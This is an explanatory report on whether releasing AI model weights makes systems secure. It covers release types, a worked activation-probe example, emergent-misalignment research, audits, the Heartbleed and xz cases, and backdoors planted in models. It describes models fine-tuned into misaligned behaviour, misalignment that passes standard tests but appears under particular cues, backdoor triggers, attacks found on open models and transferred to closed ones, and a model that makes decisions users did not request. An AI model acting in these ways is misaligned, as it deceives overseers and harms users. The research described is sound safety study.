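# Does releasing model weights make AI systems secure?

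## What is released with a model's weights, and what would "secure" mean?

An AI model's weights are the learned numbers that determine its output for a given input. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone can download, study, alter and run the model, which is then usually called an open-weight model. In July 2026 a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft argued in an open letter that publishing weights may be one of the main ways to make AI safe and secure. Critics answer that publication helps research but leaves most other harms unchanged. Judging between these views requires knowing what a release contains and what "secure" means, since people use the word for at least four different things.

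### Training, fine-tuning and inference

Most models today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. A weight is the strength of a connection between two units. A developer starts with more or less random weights, feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

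The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes the stages of this work. In pre-training, developers repeatedly adjust the weights using billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change how the finished model behaves, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding outputs that people prefer. They also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Inference is the use of the model after training. The weights stay fixed, and a computer combines them with the user's input to calculate an answer.

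Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs far more than fine-tuning one. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of development at hundreds of millions of dollars, while some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights therefore gets the results of the expensive stage for free and can cheaply change the model's behaviour, including by undoing its training to refuse harmful requests.

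### What outsiders receive

Developers release models to different degrees. Some models are available only inside the company. Most commercial models are available through an app or an API, which lets a program send requests to a model on someone else's computers. A more open release includes the weights, and the most open includes everything needed to repeat the training.

| | What an outsider receives | What the developer keeps | Examples |
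|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Answers, through an app or API; sometimes fine-tuning through the API | Weights, training data, training code | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight model | The weights, usually with code to run them | Often the training data and training code | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4, Kimi K3 |
| Fully open model | Weights, training data, training code, documentation | Little that matters for studying the model | Olmo 3, Instella-MoE |

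Releasing a model's weights gives researchers white-box access, which means they can read and change the weights and observe the activity inside the network, while API users see only outputs. The provider of a closed model can monitor requests, block a customer, or correct a fault for everyone at once, but a developer that releases the weights has none of these controls over copies running on other people's machines.

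Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, is a typical open-weight release, though an unusually large one. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, or individual weights, and Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The city's government called it the world's largest open-source model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot AI, as Willison points out, uses the term "open weight", which is more accurate because open-source software normally comes under a licence with few conditions. The K3 licence requires any business that sells access to hosted models, and takes more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially.

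By comparison, Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is fully open. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the final weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training code, the logs, and 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text (a token is a word or a piece of one). Researchers can use these to trace a line of the model's reasoning back to the text it learned from, and to check whether test questions leaked into the training data, which is hard to do when a developer withholds that data. Instella-MoE followed in September 2026 with weights from every major training stage, the recipes, the data mixtures and the code, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

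These more complete releases are of much smaller models. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and Instella-MoE has 16 billion, so K3 is nearly 90 times the size of the first and 175 times the size of the second. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days they spent on their 32-billion-parameter model, using 1,024 chips, at $2.75 million. Someone who wants full documentation and a model near the front of the field cannot currently assume that one release will provide both.

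### One request through a deployed system

People usually use a model as part of a deployed system, which also includes the servers, data, credentials, tools and settings around the model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

Suppose a housing charity runs an assistant on an open-weight model, and a caseworker asks it which of her clients have a court date this week. The application, in this case a web page, combines her question with the charity's standing instructions on how the assistant should behave. An access check compares her password with the one on record and determines which files she may see. The application then sends the text to an inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, which is software that loads a model's weights into memory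 and answers requests.

The inference server splits the text into tokens and runs them, as numbers, through the model's layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights don't contain the charity's court dates, so the model first outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the case database. Software around the model reads the request, runs the search with its own database password and adds the results to the text. The server then runs the model again. A filter may check the new output for material the charity wants to block, and the caseworker reads three names on her screen. Logs record who asked what and when, and quite possibly the three names.

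**A weight release publishes only one part of that route, the model.** The charity has to set up and maintain its own application, access check, database and database password, filter and logs. The inference server may also be free software, but it comes from another project and has its own settings. If the charity rented a closed model through an API instead, the provider would run the inference server and the model, and the charity would still maintain the rest.

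K3 shows the same division. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), explains that the company's engineers had to write new code for vLLM so it could handle part of the model's design efficiently. When the weights came out, Willison counted seven companies already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. All seven were selling the same model, but its weights do not determine how well each company protects its customers' keys.

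Only some safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use, are released with the weights. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights, so that safeguard is included in the download, although the person who downloads it can remove the safeguard with further training. Filters and monitoring run outside the model and are not included.

### Four meanings of "secure"

In one sense, a model is secure if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Moonshot AI warns that K3 falls short of this because it may make decisions the user did not ask for when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear instruction. A more sinister fault is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Such faults are in the weights, so access to the weights is most obviously relevant to this kind of security.

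Security engineers usually call a system secure if it resists intruders. An intruder might exploit a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers did not intend. They might also use a stolen password or find a misconfiguration, which is a setting that lets in people who should not have access even though the software works as written. Somebody with the charity's database password can read the client files without touching the model. A closed model's weights are also worth stealing. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Publishing the weights removes the need to steal them, but it does not make the client files any safer.

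A system's own user can also do harm with it. A fraudster can run an obedient model on a well-protected server and steal people's money, and the system will still pass both of the tests above. The marginal risk of releasing weights is the risk of such harm that release adds beyond what people could already do without it. If an equally capable model is already available for download, releasing another may add little. Bengio and colleagues caution that these additions are hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can raise the total risk a good deal even when each looks acceptable on its own.

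Finally, some people call AI secure only if no small group controls it. A customer who depends on a single provider has to accept that provider's prices, rules and decisions to withdraw models. A downloaded copy ends that dependence if the customer can run it. Running it takes compute (the chips, power and data centres needed to train or use models), and Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for K3. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access for this reason. Publishing part of a system makes it available, but whether people can use it depends on what it costs to run, how much technical skill it requires, and whether its qualities, such as the languages it handles, suit their purpose.

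The answer may differ for each of the four, and the same act can have opposite effects on them. When the weights are published, the developer loses control over each downloaded copy, so the charity no longer depends on its supplier and the fraudster is no longer subject to the supplier's monitoring.

### The letter of July 2026

Moonshot AI launched K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only through its own apps and API, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it called the most powerful closed models, but not by much. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists K3 at 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, against 92.6% for Fable 5 and 94.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a wider test of expert knowledge, where K3 scored 43.5% without tools, against 53.3% for Fable 5. *Nvidia,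 Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the launch rattled investors and that policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The political argument was therefore under way before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July. Nvidia's copy of the first version (2026) lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the security company CrowdStrike. The Next Web noted in *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all leading sellers of closed models, had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. The longer list with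 Microsoft's copy (2026), which had passed 270 names by 3 August, also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is not on it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's site that the company had never sought a ban but doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders.

Commercial interests clearly play a part. Axios observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make their money by selling access to models that only they hold. OpenAI signed, however, so the division isn't quite that neat. A company can also have a commercial reason to make a true claim.

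Most of the letter is about economics and American competitiveness, and it names neither China nor Moonshot AI. The security argument takes up two paragraphs. Closed models are not safe by default, the signatories write, because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and reliance on a few of them leaves critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". All four meanings of "secure" are in those two phrases. Against these dangers the signatories set three benefits of open weights:

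- Outside scrutiny improves models. Many researchers can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, much as programmers do with open-source software.
- Defenders gain. Attackers already use advanced AI, so those who protect computer systems need models of similar ability to detect and rehearse attacks.
- Power is less concentrated. More organisations can build and run advanced models, which leaves fewer single points of failure and more competition.

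Brookings, a think tank in Washington, has made a similar case for the first two. Only a company's own staff can examine the inside of a closed model, and the model's safeguards may block attempts to find and patch security holes. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an intrusion that July.

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Once the weights are released, the developer no longer controls them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Bengio and colleagues write that a hosting site can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but it cannot remove the copies people have already made, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. The signatories accept these risks for the sake of the benefits and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. They also ask for wider access to compute for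 startups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. A weight release supplies none of these, which suggests that even its advocates do not expect publication to be enough on its own.

The opposing thesis, which is based on that gap, is that releasing weights helps people understand models but does not by itself secure the systems those models run in or distribute power over them.

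## What can researchers learn from published weights that an API does not show?

Supporters and critics of open release agree that published weights help people understand models. But researchers can answer some questions with just an API, and other questions require more than the weights.

### What white-box access permits

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the answer. Some providers also fine-tune a model on training examples that a user supplies, but they don't share the new weights.

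A researcher who has the weights can record the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next while the model processes a text. They can also compute gradients, which show how much the output would change if a given input number or weight changed slightly. Gradients make it much easier to search for inputs that cause failures because they indicate which changes to try, while an API user has to guess and send another query. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many attacks on closed models as inefficient versions of this gradient-based search. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the closed ones.

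The researcher can also alter the model. They can switch off one component and see which abilities disappear, or add a chosen set of numbers to the activations while the model is writing, which researchers call steering. They can fine-tune the model by any method, save copies partway through, and examine each one. Because a downloaded file doesn't change, another group can run the same experiment on exactly the same model years later, whatever the developer has done since.

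### A worked example: the difference-of-means probe

A probe is a simple test that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations. Suppose an auditor suspects a model of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and wants to know whether it detects a user's politics. She collects some conversations in which users reveal conservative views and others in which they reveal liberal ones, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but assume this layer produces only two.

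The conservative conversations have an average activation of (3, 1) and the liberal ones (1, 1). The auditor subtracts the liberal average from the conservative one to get the direction (2, 0). To score an activation, she multiplies its first number by 2 and its second by 0, then adds the results. The conservative average scores 6 and the liberal average scores 2, so she sets the threshold at the midpoint, 4. A new conversation with the activation (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 5, which is above 4, so the probe classifies it as conservative.

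If the probe also classifies new conversations correctly, the auditor knows that this layer contains information correlated with users' politics, but not whether the model uses that information when it answers. The probe may also rely on something that happens to correlate with politics in her sample, such as place names. It will also label any conversation, even one unlike those she collected. The new activation's second number is 4, far from the average of 1 in both classes, which might mean that the conversation is unlike the others, but the probe ignores this number because it multiplies it by zero.

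Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could use the activations to tell the two groups apart, the auditor would have stronger evidence against this kind of sycophancy than sample answers could give her. But one failed probe shows only that one simple rule fails to separate the groups at one layer. To find out whether the model uses the information, she has to change the activations along the direction and see whether the answers change.

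### Emergent misalignment

Different groups have studied emergent misalignment with different kinds of access to models, so research on it shows what each kind contributes. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning API to train the closed model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers included no warning. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in open-weight models.

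The model's headline rate of misaligned answers, about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Researchers could tell from the answers that the effect existed, but not what had changed inside the model. OpenAI had the weights of GPT-4o, so its researchers could examine the model's internals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and work out what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

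Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features from GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and kept the roughly 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They steered the original model with each one and selected the ten that most strongly produced misalignment. The strongest was a feature they named the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed the misalignment. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to imitate malicious characters during pre-training, and that training on bad answers made it do so more often.

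Researchers outside OpenAI then looked for the same mechanism in models they could download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice in the same fields. Gemma 3 27B has a feature that responds to attempts to talk a model into an "evil" mode. Steering that feature alone raised the share of misaligned answers to 62% without any fine-tuning.

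For comparison, Vetter and colleagues also steered each model with 50 randomly chosen features, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. But only about a fifth of the features they had selected for their apparent meaning produced such answers. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it would steer the model, and some features that caused misalignment when added did not reliably correct it when subtracted. Researchers therefore still need to test whether a feature does what its label suggests.

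*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, closer to the auditor's probe, that shows why. The researchers fine-tuned models from four families on insecure code and looked for a single direction that the training had left in the activations. In the Qwen model, the direction was nearly perfect as a probe, with 99.6% separability, while the same procedure after training on secure code gave 50.0%, no better than chance. Adding the direction to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned did little, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model strongly suppressed the behaviour being studied, which was the appearance of code in answers to questions that didn't call for any. The behaviour seems to depend on the direction, but the direction alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. This behaviour is mild, and Vetter and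 colleagues used a different kind of direction and a different measure, so the result doesn't contradict the 62% they obtained.

Access to activations may also help researchers prevent and repair misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards, which might one day allow a warning before training starts. Steering a model's activations has so far only partly repaired misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2% with one method and 20.8% with another.

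### Were the open weights necessary?

Researchers did not need published weights to discover that training on insecure code can cause misalignment, at least in GPT-4o, because a fine-tuning API was enough. In the later paper *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues also worked mainly through OpenAI's API, and found a serious problem with a remedy that had looked promising. Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 harmless examples. The models then passed the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original training data, for instance by asking for the answer as a Python string.

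Mixing harmless examples into the training data from the start hid the problem in the same way. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt asked for a Python string, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Finding this required better questions but no access to the activations. The group then reproduced the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

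Open weights were more useful for finding out how general the effect is, since tests on GPT-4o alone could easily have made it look like a general rule. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open models, where it mostly did not. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two.

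The researchers also saved copies of the open models during training and found that misalignment appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved no worse than a copy trained on secure code. A developer could stop training at that point. OpenAI's API did not give the researchers intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they had to lower the learning rate instead (making smaller adjustments at each step), which removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

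Published weights are sometimes closer to a convenience for researchers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning through OpenAI's API, and in two large Qwen models after fine-tuning through Tinker, a hosted training service. For that comparison, the open Qwen models were in practice also used through an interface. However, OpenAI's service adjusted all the weights and Tinker's adjusted only a small added set, so differences between the GPT and Qwen models could partly reflect the training method.

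Explaining the mechanism required white-box access but not published weights, since OpenAI's own staff did it with a closed model. Publishing the weights lets other researchers check the result. Nobody outside OpenAI can look for the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. In Llama, whose weights are public, Vetter and colleagues identified four features, three of which Arditi and Chen had already reported in 2025 using a different selection method. Vetter and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders that earlier researchers had trained. They could do this because every copy of an open model has the same weights, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy works on all of them.

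The original experiment will soon be hard to repeat. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in its API, along with all their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. These include the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Schreiber and Goldstein used. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, lists 31 March 2027 as the retirement date for fine-tuned copies of that version. OpenAI also studied emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model that its *Deprecations* page listed for shutdown on 23 October 2026. OpenAI may keep the weights, and it offers some customers continued access by arrangement, but outside researchers who doubt one of these results can no longer count on being able to rerun the experiment. Researchers can repeat the experiments on Llama and Qwen for as long as somebody keeps the files.

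The same permanence prevents a developer from recalling a faulty release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that OpenAI could reverse an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but could not have taken back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. However, the ability to withdraw a dangerous model also lets a developer withdraw one that researchers are using in an experiment.

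In this line of research, open weights were not needed for the discovery, but they helped in testing how far it generalises, and outsiders needed them to study the mechanism. That last use matters most for the claim in the July letter, because outside scrutiny is supposed to check a company's account of its own model.

### Audits and access for vetted researchers

Unlike a scientist, who can study whichever model is available, an auditor has to judge a particular one. When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly been limited to sending queries and reading the answers, as far as was publicly known. Some in the industry thought this was enough. In 2021, Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

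Casper and colleagues replied that queries can reveal faults but cannot prove that a model has none, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying problem. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the model behaved well or a filter caught its mistake. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the knowledge to fulfil them, which an auditor can check by fine-tuning it.

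*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. It points out that AI systems are well suited to this method because auditors can easily query them repeatedly, and the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A minimum need not be sufficient, so this is compatible with the view that some audits need more access. But it is a useful warning against treating weight inspection as a replacement for testing the whole deployed system.

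Later work on emergent misalignment gives some support to both views. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained passed the usual tests but were still misaligned in the right context, the kind of failure Casper and colleagues feared. However, further black-box testing exposed them. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature distinguished aligned from misaligned models, and sometimes revealed misalignment before the models' sampled answers did. They proposed using such checks as an early-warning system. It is harder to say whether the feature would also catch a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular cue, which matters for finding backdoors.

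Casper and colleagues proposed giving auditors "de facto white-box access", which would let them run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it. They did not conclude that developers should publish their weights. They say this access would permit every white-box technique they list. An auditor could submit analyses through a special research API, perhaps after testing them on a mock version of the model. Or the auditor could work at the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear facilities, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing.

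Giving auditors internal data through an API would have clear advantages over publishing the weights. They could examine the strongest closed models, including unreleased ones, and a fraudster would gain nothing. But some combinations of internal data would let a user reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to decide which requests to refuse. Casper and colleagues called designing a suitable API an open research problem, and they expected developers to limit access unless the law required otherwise.

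OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 gave outsiders a limited form of access to a closed model's weights by letting them fine-tune it through an API. This kind of access has since been shrinking. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Researchers who used the service to discover or investigate emergent misalignment would have to find another route today. They could work on an open-weight model without OpenAI's permission.

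Vetted access is much better than publication for checking whether a particular closed model is safe, since studying Llama reveals little about a specific fault in GPT-6. Publication has an advantage for studying how such models work in general, because many groups can pursue ideas the developer would not have chosen and check one another's results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek R1, which was close to the most capable models at the time. In practice, the cost of running the largest models keeps some researchers from using either route.

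### What the weights leave out

Vetter and colleagues found features that cause misalignment and wanted to know where those features came from. If the models had learned them in pre-training, some of the pre-training text should activate them strongly. The developers of the four models had not disclosed that text, so the researchers searched for strong activations in one million web documents from an open collection instead. They found recurring stories of villains, domination and harmful agents.

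They then fine-tuned models on these documents, which did not reliably cause misalignment, although question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. Malicious content alone is therefore not enough, and the format or the machine-written phrasing seems to matter. This finding is about fine-tuning and leaves the original question partly open, because no one outside the companies can say whether Llama or Gemma was trained on the documents, or what would have happened if the developers had removed them. Wang and colleagues could train their sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's actual pre-training data, which researchers do not get when they download a model's weights.

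Casper and colleagues (2024) also concluded that even full access to the weights does not let an auditor evaluate the training data or the development process. For that, an auditor needs what they call outside-the-box access, which covers data, code, documentation, and the results of the developer's own tests. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found a similar view among some users of open models in *Open AI in the Wild*, a study of discussions on a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Some members refused to call a model open source unless its developer had released the data and code needed to rebuild it, while others were content with any release they could use.

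Researchers who can't see a model's training data can also misread an experiment without noticing. They often test new training methods on open-weight models by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems and measuring the improvement. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the model has already seen the test problems earlier in training, rewards unrelated to correctness can work as well as real ones. The method then appears to teach mathematics when it may only be bringing out remembered answers. They released a version of Olmo 3 for this kind of experiment, with a training set from which they had removed overlaps with the earlier data.

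Full records also let researchers trace a behaviour to its cause. In September 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, used the institute's open data and code for the later stages of training to predict how that training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the wider gains in ability. With the weights alone, Goodfire could have found the unwanted behaviour and perhaps the features that drove it, but would have had no training examples to trace the behaviour to.

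Fully open models also come in families built for comparison. Pythia, from 2023, is a set of models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and researchers have used its intermediate checkpoints to study how models memorise text and acquire new abilities. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released a successor. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) describes it as five fully open models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, small enough to study with modest compute.

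Some behaviour may not appear in models as small as the fully open ones, whose training data outsiders can inspect. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while the largest fully open models that Ettinger and colleagues compare with Olmo 3 have 70 billion. Bad medical advice produces the effect in much smaller models, so researchers can trace that version back to its training data. But outsiders cannot see the training data of the models in which insecure code, the case that started the research, produces the effect most reliably.

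## Does public inspection find flaws in weights as it does in source code?

The signatories of the July letter expect outside researchers to find weaknesses in published models, as programmers do in open-source software, where anyone can read the source code (the instructions that programmers write). This expectation draws on two older ideas. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers have generalized this into the rule that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. In the 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond added that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that a fault that baffles one reader is likely to be obvious to another. He called this Linus's law, after the creator of Linux.

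The success of open-source software lends some support to the case for public inspection. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) cites estimates that 76% to 99% of commercial codebases contain open-source components, and attributes this to anyone being able to inspect the code and fix its flaws. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes software security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate a response and spread the patch. In a closed project, a single vendor has to do all four. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, adds that secrecy protects code less than it used to, because AI tools can increasingly work out what a compiled program does. Brookings similarly argues that open models are easier to evaluate.

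Kerckhoffs's rule doesn't show that publishing a model's weights makes it safe. Under the rule, designers should not rely on a secret design, but they still keep a key secret, and an open-weight model has no separate key. Its training to refuse harmful requests is in the weights, where anyone who downloads the model can undo it. The rule is still a good reason to distrust a closed model that is safe only while its weights stay secret.

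### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Public inspection has a mixed record even at finding flaws in source code. Heartbleed was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, open-source software that many websites use to encrypt connections. To check that a connection is still open, one computer can send another a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send five letters, claim to have sent 60,000, and receive the five letters followed by whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords. A breach that began with Heartbleed exposed the data of about 4.5 million patients of an American hospital chain.

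The faulty code was public for two years, from March 2012 until April 2014. One of OpenSSL's core developers had reviewed the change and missed the error. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) notes that OpenSSL had only one full-time worker and that its code was too complex for most of the tools that search programs for such faults. Google's security team found the flaw by reading the source code. Less than two weeks later, engineers at Codenomicon found it independently by fuzzing, or sending a program many malformed inputs to see how it reacts. Fuzzing doesn't require the source code, so only one of the two discoveries clearly depended on openness.

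Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years winning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor, hidden code that would let the holder of a particular private key run commands on other people's servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as test files. The script that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, so a programmer who read only the repository would not have seen that script.

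Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes how he found the backdoor. A login attempt on his machine took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and a tool that checks for memory errors was reporting faults. Freund, a Microsoft developer who stressed that he was not a security researcher, traced the delay to xz. Because the project was open, he could compare the releases with the repository and publish his analysis, to which two other programmers had already contributed. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the affected versions into finished releases. Openness helped Freund complete the investigation, but a chance observation led him to start it, and openness had also allowed Jia Tan to join the project.

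Nobody can read a file of weights line by line and see what it does, so it is more like xz's test files than xz's source code. The closest equivalents to source code are the training data and training code, which most developers of open-weight models do not release.

### How developers repair code and weights

| Step | A bug such as Heartbleed | A flaw in released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A reader spots the faulty lines, or a test provokes a wrong response | Someone sees the model behave badly |
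| Locate | Programmers trace the fault to particular lines | Researchers look for the responsible activity, which may involve many layers |
| Correct | A programmer edits the lines | The developer trains the model further, or retrains it from an earlier stage |
| Review | Others read the edit and run the tests | Others run the tests, since the edit may change billions of numbers |
| Distribute | Users install an update | Users download a new model, and modified copies of the old one keep the flaw |

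Finding where a flaw shows up in the weights does not necessarily reveal its cause. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Weights in the early layers revealed the phrase, but after Khilar restored all those weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of the test prompts. *LLM Forensics* (Inria, 2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when they encounter a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed the switch, so it is sometimes possible to locate the cause.

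Further training may hide a flaw instead of removing it, as Dubiński and colleagues found with emergent misalignment. Reviewers are also less able to catch a bad repair in weights than in source code. The Heartbleed fix took only a few lines, and a programmer can quickly see that it adds a missing length check. Reviewers learn very little from comparing a model's old and new weights number by number, so they have to test the new version again, including on tasks that the old one handled well.

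Old copies are a problem for software too. In July 2019, five years after the fix, a search still found about 91,000 devices vulnerable to Heartbleed. But people who updated OpenSSL could expect everything else to work as before, while a retrained model may behave differently on unrelated tasks. Many people also use versions that someone else has fine-tuned, and whoever did so has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. Casper and colleagues note in a 2026 paper that open-weight models are often modified many times in this way, in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a fault.

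However, people who hold the weights can act without the developer. If the housing charity found that its model was giving tenants wrong deadlines, it could test the model on past cases, fine-tune it, add a filter, or run a different model on the same inference server. It could also return to an earlier version, as Linux distributions did soon after Freund's report. Customers of a closed model have to wait for the provider to fix a flaw and can check the fix only by sending queries. The charity would still need someone who can make these changes, and a replacement that doesn't have the same flaw.

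### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

Ordinary faults tend to show up as people use a model. A backdoor is harder to find because an attacker designs it to stay inactive during testing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a buyer could ever be sure of finding one. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell rejected applicants a tiny change that will get their applications approved, such as a different last digit in the amount requested.

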